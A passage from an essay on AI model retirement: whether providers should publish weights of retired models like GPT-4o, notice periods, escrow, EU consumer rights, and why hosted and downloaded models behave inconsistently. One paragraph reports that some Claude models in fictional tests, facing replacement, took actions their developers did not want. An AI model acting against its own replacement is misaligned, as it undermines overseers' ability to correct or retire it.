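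Even a conscientious user may have reasons to delay installing a repair. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open-weight model to summarize medical notes and spent months checking the results. When the developer publishes a repaired version, the hospital has to repeat the fine-tuning and the checks, because its own fine-tuning is in the old weights. If the flaw looks unlikely to affect medical notes, keeping the old version may be sensible. Other users will never hear about the repair, since a developer has no list of everyone who holds a copy.

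Ordinary users who downloaded a model to avoid its replacement are the most likely to keep a version with a known fault, though some will know about the fault and accept it. Faults in old models may matter less as other people move to newer ones. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about attackers, who may lose interest in older models once better ones are available.

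### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a limited version of this position. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering restrictions. Anthropic had not signed an industry letter supporting open weights, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website.

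He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones in these respects. He wrote that it is very difficult to add guardrails to them or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released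 they cannot be withdrawn". He still opposed banning American businesses from using them, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures:

- Governments should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- They should act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
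- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

He thought such testing would have to be global to work. In his view, people should wait for the test results before deciding whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

Under these proposals, OpenAI could still publish GPT-4o's weights if the model passed. Amodei is concerned with models that could help cause a catastrophe, and Toh and Jain also favor open weights for models of deliberately limited capability. The sycophancy episode is good evidence that providers discover faults late, but that fault was much milder than the ones these proposals are meant to prevent.

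Amodei would test open and closed models alike, but tests can miss faults. If a fault turns up after release, the provider of a closed model can still withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model can no longer keep the fault from spreading.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", and said he had held the same views for years.

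Outsiders can't check a person's goals, so his proposals are a better guide. The testing requirement would apply to Anthropic's own models, which counts in his favor. The measures on chips and distillation would slow Chinese competitors, many of which publish their weights, so Anthropic could benefit from these measures without any ban.

Z.AI, which is known for publishing weights, also accepts that nobody can withdraw them after release, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, so the claim does not depend on Anthropic's honesty. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Until then, it could still have decided not to release them.

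### Who decides what counts as a repair

The main objection to this argument is that the provider decides what counts as a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI agreed with the users who complained that the update was faulty. But users in the trial had seemed to like the same update, and the company concluded that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". If a provider may overrule people who enjoy flattery, it may also overrule people who prefer GPT-4o to its successors. OpenAI exercised the same kind of judgment in September 2025, when it began routing distressed GPT-4o users' messages to a model they hadn't chosen.

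If the successors were clearly safer, the provider could at least say that it had judged well. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. Each model went through 14 scripted conversations five times, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. Each conversation had ten user messages, so the test produced 2,100 answers in all. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six measures.

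Crisis detection, one of the six, means recognizing signs of danger and responding appropriately. Advice safety means avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were really alike.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
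| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Weighted total of all six measures | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger but worse at holding back advice. In a conversation where a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress, GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

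GPT-4o's scores varied widely for detecting crises but were fairly steady for caution about advice, while GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern.

The totals do not show that either model was safer overall, and they depend on how much each measure counts. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection 30% of the total and advice safety 20% because they consider a missed crisis the most serious error. That is reasonable, but if those two weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score about 9.2. Whether the new model was an improvement therefore depends on which errors are considered most serious, and OpenAI decides that for everyone when it replaces one model with another.

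The scores do not support campaigners' claim that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. But finding no difference does not prove that there was none, and a rubric may not capture the qualities of tone that users missed. Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments and overlooked its failures, but they did not test this, and no human users took part in the experiment.

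The results also call for caution because the AI judge came from a company that the first author founded, and nobody had yet validated its scores against those of human clinicians. The models ran through the API with a short system prompt, without ChatGPT's memory or its other safeguards. GPT-5-mini is also not the model that OpenAI offered to most subscribers who lost GPT-4o, so the results are little evidence of how GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 behaves. Five runs of each conversation are too few to put much weight on the result for any single scenario.

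Even so, the study partly supports the case for recall. If its scores are roughly right, a preserved copy of GPT-4o would be more likely than the newer model to miss a teenager's crisis, and no provider could correct that copy. The study also gives critics of recall some support, because a newer model that is more likely to give risky advice is hard to describe simply as a repaired version of the old one.

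Somebody other than the provider could make such judgments. Toh and Jain want regulators, not developers, to decide who may use which models, and a similar body could in principle rule on disputed repairs. Defenders of recall can also reply that a provider can reverse its mistakes as long as it keeps the old weights. OpenAI, for example, brought GPT-4o back after the protests in August 2025. But only OpenAI could restore the model, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 even though users protested again.

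## The case for binding providers without releasing weights

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT with fifteen days' notice because it had never committed to a longer period. People who take the middle position would require providers to make commitments to users without requiring them to release weights. Someone who relies on a model needs to know how long it will stay the same, to get enough notice before it is retired, and to have some way to leave or to get it back. A provider can owe its users all of this and still withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. Similarly, a lease protects tenants who don't own the building by requiring the landlord to give notice before ending the tenancy, but it still lets the landlord enter at once to stop a gas leak.

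The position also has option value because it keeps the choice to release weights open until people know more. A provider that has made promises about a model can still publish its weights in five years, but it can't take them back once they are published. Providers already use several of the measures this position needs, though mostly for developers who pay for the API and seldom for people who use a chat app.

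### Snapshots, and the GPT-4o that never had one

A snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model that the provider says it will not change while that version remains available. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. In OpenAI's API, a request for gpt-4o-2024-11-20 always goes to the version dated November 20, 2024, while the alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time. Google also offers aliases, which it switches automatically when it publishes a new stable version.

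A provider that offers snapshots can still recall one of them. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4o's March and April 2025 versions as separate snapshots, it could have withdrawn the sycophantic April version without affecting anyone using the March version.

OpenAI did not offer either. On March 27, 2025, according to Wu, it said that developers could reach ChatGPT's updated GPT-4o through chatgpt-4o-latest, and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. By about August 2026 it still had not done so, and the newest GPT-4o snapshot dated from November 2024. The GPT-4o in ChatGPT therefore had no fixed public copy for almost eleven months before its retirement. When OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026, the behavior that many campaigners wanted was gone from the API as well.

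OpenAI told users in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the retired models "will continue to be available in the API". That was true of the older snapshots, which had the same name as the model people missed but different weights.

Developers had at least received about three months' warning about chatgpt-4o-latest, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended replacing it with gpt-5.1-chat-latest, another alias, and lists that model's shutdown date as July 23, 2026, so developers who followed the advice in February had to move again five months later.

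Only the provider can change how a snapshot behaves, by quietly changing the weights or by changing a filter in front of them. A customer can send the same test questions every week, but the software draws tokens at random, so small changes are hard to tell from chance. Users of chat apps have even less information, since they choose a model by a name such as GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI has changed what that name refers to.

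### How much notice providers give

When OpenAI retires a model from its API, it emails the customers using it, names a replacement and sets a shutdown date. Customers can run the same requests through both models, compare the answers and adjust their software. After the shutdown date, requests to the old model fail. Anthropic and Google follow much the same procedure with different minimum periods. The table gives the terms OpenAI had published by mid-November 2026 and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* from October and Google's *Gemini deprecations* from June.

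| Provider | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants and image models, perhaps two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | "Advance notice" of no fixed length, and an earliest possible shutdown date | Gemini 2.5 Pro: not before October 16, 2026, sixteen months after its release |

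A minimum notice period can easily become the usual one. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice, but since December 2025 every notice on its list has been between 60 and 62 days. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, which gives customers more information than a notice period alone. Claude Opus 4.1, whose snapshot is dated August 5, 2025, lasted exactly a year. These dates apply only on platforms that Anthropic operates, and customers who use the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud depend on those companies' schedules.

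OpenAI's policy allows less than its stated minimum notice when safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, and nothing in the policy obviously places these models in a class with a minimum shorter than six months. OpenAI did not cite safety or compliance, or publish any other reason with the notice, though it may have had one.

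Other researchers will probably be unable to repeat Wu's sorting of the #keep4o posts after January 14, because it depended on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but an independent researcher probably could not afford that.

When OpenAI retires a model, customers who fine-tuned it lose their fine-tuned versions. The replacement may also lack a feature they used. Anthropic's newer models, including Sonnet 5.5, its recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5, reject any request that changes the temperature from its default, so a researcher who had set it low to get steadier answers can no longer do so after switching.

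If a provider gives less notice than it promised, a customer's remedy depends on the contract. A policy on a documentation page may give no right to compensation. Even a year's notice does little for someone who thinks no other model can be Rui.

### Stored weights

The most relevant promise for that person is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025. To avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, but added that much remained to be done to give people practical access to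 old models.

Anthropic stores the weights of its retired models, but former users cannot use them. Storing a model is cheap, whereas offering it to the public means keeping machines ready to run it, however few people use it. Anthropic says that this cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and gives that as its reason for retiring models.

Anthropic stores the weights partly because, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took actions their developers would not have wanted. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less final. If they do, stored weights would make recall safer for the provider as well as less disruptive for users.

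Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. After retiring the model on January 5, 2026, it announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its chat service could keep using it and that developers could apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, which was also true of GPT-4o. But it made no similar commitment for later models, and in its current policy it only "hopes" to make past models public again at some point.

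Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available after retiring it shows that a provider can offer a retired model indefinitely without publishing it, and can still switch it off if a serious fault appears. But access depends heavily on the provider's goodwill, since Anthropic could end access to Opus 3 tomorrow without breaking its promise to keep the weights. A court could also order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission required of the photo-app maker Everalbum in 2021. The promise lasts only as long as the company, so it would not oblige a buyer of Anthropic's assets to keep the weights if Anthropic failed.

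### Escrow with a third party

Businesses that buy important software sometimes guard against the supplier's failure by using escrow. The supplier deposits the source code with an independent agent, and the contract lists events, typically bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the product, after which the agent hands it to the customer. The same could work for a model:

1. The provider deposits the weights, the code that runs them and the settings and system prompt that users were accustomed to.
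2. The agent runs the deposit on test questions and compares the answers with those of the live service.
3. A listed event occurs.
4. The agent passes the model to a hosting company, which serves it to the former users under the contract's conditions.

The conditions could require the host to keep safety filters in place and to withdraw the model if a named authority asked. Nobody would publish the weights, so recall would remain possible.

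None of the three providers offers this in its retirement policy. The usual list of events would not have helped GPT-4o's users either, because OpenAI had neither gone bankrupt nor stopped maintaining ChatGPT. The contract would have to list retirement as an event, and a company has little reason to let someone else sell a model that competes with its newer ones. A large customer might be able to insist on that term, but an individual subscriber could not.

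A deposit also carries risks that a promise does not. The provider might hand over an incomplete or outdated version, which is why the test in the second step matters. Someone might steal the weights from the agent, which would amount to an unplanned release. A government that barred foreigners from using a model, as happened in June 2026, could give the same order to the agent or the host. An agent in another country would help only if the provider could legally send the weights there.

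### A consumer's right to leave

European consumers already have some legal protection against changes to a digital service. Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 limits changes to digital content and services that go beyond what is needed to keep them in line with the contract. A company may make such a change to a continuing service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. The article applies to consumer contracts made since January 1, 2022.

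If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company must also describe it reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or of the change, whichever comes later, and recover money paid for the remaining period. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

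The rule suits the middle position well. These conditions don't apply to a repair that keeps the service secure and working as agreed, so a provider could still fix an urgent fault. A provider can also avoid cancellations by keeping the old version available, which is what #keep4o asked for.

The remedy is modest, however. A subscriber in Berlin who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 could at best have cancelled and recovered the unused part of the subscription, which would have been a few weeks' fees for someone who paid monthly. That wouldn't have restored access to GPT-4o. Users of the free version had no fee to recover, and the directive doesn't cover businesses unless national law extends it to them.

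It is unclear whether anyone has invoked Article 19 against an AI provider, so how it applies to a change of model is open to interpretation. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT offers a changing set of models and that losing one is minor when better ones remain. The directive's preamble somewhat supports this argument, because it bases the test on the normal features of services of the same type. A subscriber might answer that the model is a chatbot's main feature and that they paid in order to use GPT-4o. If a company had ignored Article 19's conditions altogether, the subscriber could also argue that the service no longer matched the contract. The directive's general remedy is for the company to bring the service back in line with the contract, unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. A court that accepted the argument might order the company to restore the model, but this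 would be far from the ordinary use of Article 19.

### Opening models in stages

The measures described so far keep the weights with the provider or its agent permanently. Others would delay publication until the risks are clearer. One is staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, widening access step by step and publishing the weights last. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the technical safeguards for open-weight models because it lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans.

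Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones that determine how far a release may go. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions, including malicious ones. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend it.

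They assess risk by where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more danger than society can withstand. They would set a lower capability limit for open models than for hosted ones, because a provider can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and access controls only while it hosts the model.

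Toh and Jain start from what people need a model for. Their three tiers are as follows.

| Tier | Capability | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registered users, with stricter terms as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organizations, with full records of use | Not downloadable |

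Toh and Jain judge a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. They assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. A model with modest capability that can act for long periods without supervision would therefore be in the frontier tier, and a developer couldn't lower a model's tier by calling it educational.

GPT-4o might fall in the middle tier on these criteria, since it mainly answers messages and newer models have long surpassed it. But its safety record also depends on whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If they don't, Toh and Jain would give the model the narrowest access its tier permits or move it up a tier until there is better evidence. They also allow training compute, which doesn't change as a model ages, to set a minimum tier.

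The two proposals give the decision to different people. The zones are a tool for developers, who can weigh risks and benefits in their own way. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, because developers' quick classifications of their own models are unverified, and legal thresholds, though authoritative, are slow and coarse. CFG had pointed out in 2025 that if companies decide, one developer may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes an equivalent model after minimal evaluation. CFG would open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish.

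These criteria concern when a developer may publish a model, but none requires it to do so. OpenAI could find that GPT-4o falls well within the green zone and still withhold the weights. Tiered release would protect users of retired models only if it also required developers to publish.

### Publishing old models once stronger ones are common

Such a duty could apply to old models. A provider would promise to retest an old model, either a fixed time after retiring it or once open models of similar ability were common, and to publish the weights if it passed. In August 2025 the AI company xAI did something similar, though it had no duty to, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year.

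The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If anyone can already download five models that write malware better than GPT-4o, releasing GPT-4o adds little risk. Tse and colleagues accept this and ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance when a model is well below the frontier. The wait for a model to fall that far behind need not be very long. CFG cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. GPT-4o was 21 months old when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

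However, that calculation concerns the harm a model helps people do to others. The known faults of GPT-4o mostly endangered the person talking to it, and they remain harmful even when more capable models exist. A test before release would have to cover those faults too, and nobody could recall the model afterwards. Delaying the release reduces the harm an irreversible release can do, but doesn't eliminate it. Users also have to do without the model until the release unless the provider keeps it available.

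This promise is the easiest for the provider to break, because it comes due years later, when different managers may be in charge and the users who cared may have moved on. Depositing the weights in escrow with a publication date would make it harder to break. The escrow agent would then need authority to stop publication if the final test went badly.

### What a revisable promise is worth

Advocates of release object that all of these protections leave someone able to take the model away. A provider can rewrite its policy, as OpenAI recently did. In early August 2026, OpenAI's three-month minimum notice applied only to specialized variants of its models. By mid-November, OpenAI had added image-generation models to that category and dropped a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forced an early retirement. On November 10, it gave users of gpt-image-2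 three months' notice, compared with the six months that users of its predecessor had received.

OpenAI's list includes whisper-1, a speech-recognition model that the company will shut down on February 26, 2027. Because OpenAI published Whisper's weights in 2022, customers who prefer the old model can run it themselves or find another host. Users of GPT-4o's last snapshots won't have that option in January.

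No notice period would have withstood the June 2026 directive, but defenders of the middle position can reply that a promise with exceptions can still be worth having. Government orders of that kind are rare, while OpenAI's November list alone contains more than thirty scheduled shutdowns, which are what notice periods are meant for. With the GPT-4o snapshots, OpenAI seems to have fallen short of its own six-month minimum, but developers still got 92 days to prepare, while ChatGPT users, who had been promised no fixed period, got fifteen. Nobody outside the company can show that the policy caused the difference. Without the published minimum, though, people would have had no standard for criticizing the October notice as too short.

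They can also point out that providers seldom offer to publish weights. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's weights when campaigners asked for them, and a company that sells access to its best model has strong reasons to keep the weights private. It gives up far less by promising a year's notice, a dated snapshot of each version its subscribers use, or access on request after a model is retired. If users and lawmakers have limited influence over providers, they may get more protection by asking for these commitments instead.

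The reply is weakest where users need protection from the provider itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote their own retirement policies, and each can shorten its own notice period. A contract with penalties or a statute with a minimum period would be harder to revise, and could still contain an exception for dangerous faults. Someone else would have to check that the provider used the exception honestly, because otherwise it could call any unpopular retirement a safety measure.

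## Does a downloaded model keep behaving the same way?

Providers can change their promises, but they can't alter a model file on a customer's computer. Advocates of releasing weights rely on this, and they also assume, seldom examining the assumption, that a model will keep behaving the same way if its file stays the same. Anyone can check that the file is unchanged, but the model's behavior also depends on who runs it and on what software and hardware they use.

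### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file almost certainly gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user can save the hash when they download the model and compute it again years later. If the two hashes match, the weights haven't changed. If the original hash also matches one the developer published, the user has the developer's file.

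A large model comes as a folder of files, some of which hold the weights while others specify how to split text into tokens and format a conversation. An owner should hash all of them, because a change to any of them can affect the answers. But a hash only verifies the files on the disk, not the calculation the computer performs with them. Someone who rents a model can't check even the files, since a host could publish the correct hash and run something else.

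### Why the same file gives different answers

Most of the variation that users see is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. The computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, so an owner can repeat them by reusing the seed. An owner can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. Even with this setting, known as greedy decoding, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

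Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

To compute each score, a model adds up thousands of products. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using a server can therefore change the last digits of a score. In an essay that Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this varying load the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. A different chip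 or a new software version can also change the order of the sums.

Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose "eggs" scores 5.02 and "butter" 5.00, so greedy decoding picks "eggs". If rounding on another machine raises the score of "butter" by 0.03 to 5.03, the software picks "butter" instead. An error of that size is realistic because in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, neighboring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. The software uses the chosen word to calculate the next scores, so the two answers can keep diverging. One may go on to tell the cook to whisk the eggs and the other to melt the butter.

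Researchers have measured how often this happens:

- Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers.
- Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Across six small models and three sets of test questions, between 49% and 100% of prompts got a different answer.
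- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

The 9% variation amounts to only about three problems, because the set has 30. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all the variation, but it needs more memory and time. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This slows the main calculations by about 20%, and the results can still differ between types of chip.

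People who run a small model at home can keep its behavior consistent more easily. If they send it one request at a time, the batch size never changes, and they can keep the same chip and software for years. Their copy may then reproduce its outputs more exactly than any hosted model, at least until they have to replace the computer.

### Chance variation and changed behavior

Someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth cares about its disposition, meaning how likely it is to answer in one way or another, rather than its exact words. Rounding hardly affects this. At a temperature of 1, the scores become probabilities of 50.5% for "eggs" and 49.5% for "butter" on the first machine, and 49.8% and 50.2% on the second. In a thousand requests, the first machine would write "eggs" about 505 times and the second about 498 times, a difference nobody would notice. Greedy decoding exaggerates the difference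 because it always picks the word with the highest score, however small its lead.

A researcher repeating Wu's sorting of posts on a new machine could see a few borderline posts change category, but the percentages should barely move. If fine-tuning made the model write "butter" nine times out of ten, that would be a change of disposition, and more runs would only make it clearer.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, is closer to fine-tuning in this respect. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 is permanently rounded to 0.14. The errors are the same in every conversation, so they don't average out. Their effect depends on the model and the number of bits, but a user who quantizes a model to fit a cheaper machine is to some extent keeping a different model. Some developers avoid the problem by training for low precision.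 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K3 this way and published its weights mostly at 4 bits, so users who run them at that precision lose nothing compared with the published version.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can do more damage. Before a model processes a conversation, software marks where each turn begins and ends, following a chat template that comes with the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The test measured tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to search the web. On about 4,000 requests, the engineer's copy made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

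The engineer found three faults. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. The template also garbled empty messages. And vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. Moonshot corrected the template, and valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The repairs did not change the weights. Anyone who had downloaded K2 earlier and never updated it still had the faulty template, and their copy would have passed a hash check.

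Even then, the copy behaved differently from Moonshot's service. It sometimes called tools that the user had not offered, which Moonshot prevents with a separate component that vLLM lacked.

Providers also make such mistakes on their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The software failed to select the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

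### The same model from different hosts

Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a host. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether hosts of four Llama models were serving what Meta had published. They sent the same prompts to Meta's weights and to each host, and measured how often two answers had the same text in the same position. They then calculated:

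average match within Meta's answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two of Meta's answers match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two of the host's, but one of Meta's answers and one of the host's match at 24%. The result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. The researchers then worked out how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

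In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, the addresses where hosts offer particular models. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. The test can't identify the cause, which might be quantization, a hidden watermark or a badly implemented setting.

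A dishonest host could try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such hosts. The test compares a single answer from the host with many from a local copy.

Karvonen and colleagues found a more direct way to distinguish rounding from a real difference. They feed a host's answer into a trusted copy of the model and, at each token, subtract the score of the host's choice from the highest score. If "eggs" scores highest at 5.02 and the host wrote "butter", which scores 5.00, the gap is 0.02, which looks like rounding. If the host wrote a word that scores 3.00, the gap is 2.02, and many gaps that large would mean the host is running something else.

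In November 2025, the researchers applied this to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, using 2,000 prompts and collecting about 500,000 tokens of answers from each host. Groq was close to the published 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers stress that a higher score means a different setup, not necessarily a worse one.

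Hosts also change what they serve over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, using the probabilities the models gave to single tokens. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, for an explanation. Both replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

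This doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, because the method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities, and most of the endpoints it covered may have been open-weight. But a customer who rents an open-weight model can't assume that it will stay the same. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's model-comparison site, warns that some hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision without telling anyone.

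It has become cheaper to check whether a model behind an API has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need token probabilities. The method looks for prompts where a tiny change in the model has a large effect on the answers, such as prompts with two almost equally likely answers, and sends them repeatedly. The paper reports testing it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and puts its cost at a thirtieth of the alternatives'.

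Some developers now test hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts, and attributes many complaints about its models to hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings. The company published a set of tests that takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. One test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those of the official service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits if customers distrust other hosts, but the vLLM case suggests that the faults are real.

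Customers who find such a fault can switch hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1, a popular open-weight model. Switching could still take some work, because hosts differed in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. The researchers, who run a service that passes requests between hosts, did not establish that the hosts' answers were equally good.

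Customers in the study also kept using older models after newer ones came out, probably because they had already tested the old version and adjusted their prompts to it. Hosts have less reason to keep a model that hardly anyone uses, and some older variants in the study had fewer hosts than their successors. But if the last host drops a model, anyone with the weights can run it elsewhere.

### What it costs to do without a host

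The memory needed for a model's parameters, or weights, is roughly their number times the bits used for each, divided by 8 to give bytes. Moonshot AI's official description of the model, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that is 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The true figure is somewhat higher because some parts of K3 use more than 4 bits, according to SGLang, another program for running models. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, gives 102.75 GB of weights on each of sixteen chips, or about 1.6 terabytes in all. By SGLang's figures, a conversation that reaches K3's limit of a million tokens takes up about 27 GB more on every chip.

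The table compares K3 with two smaller models, using the chip prices that Solaiman and colleagues gave in early 2025.

| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware | Price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 4 GB | A personal computer | Nothing extra |
| gpt-oss-120b, at 4 bits | About 60 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | About $25,000 |
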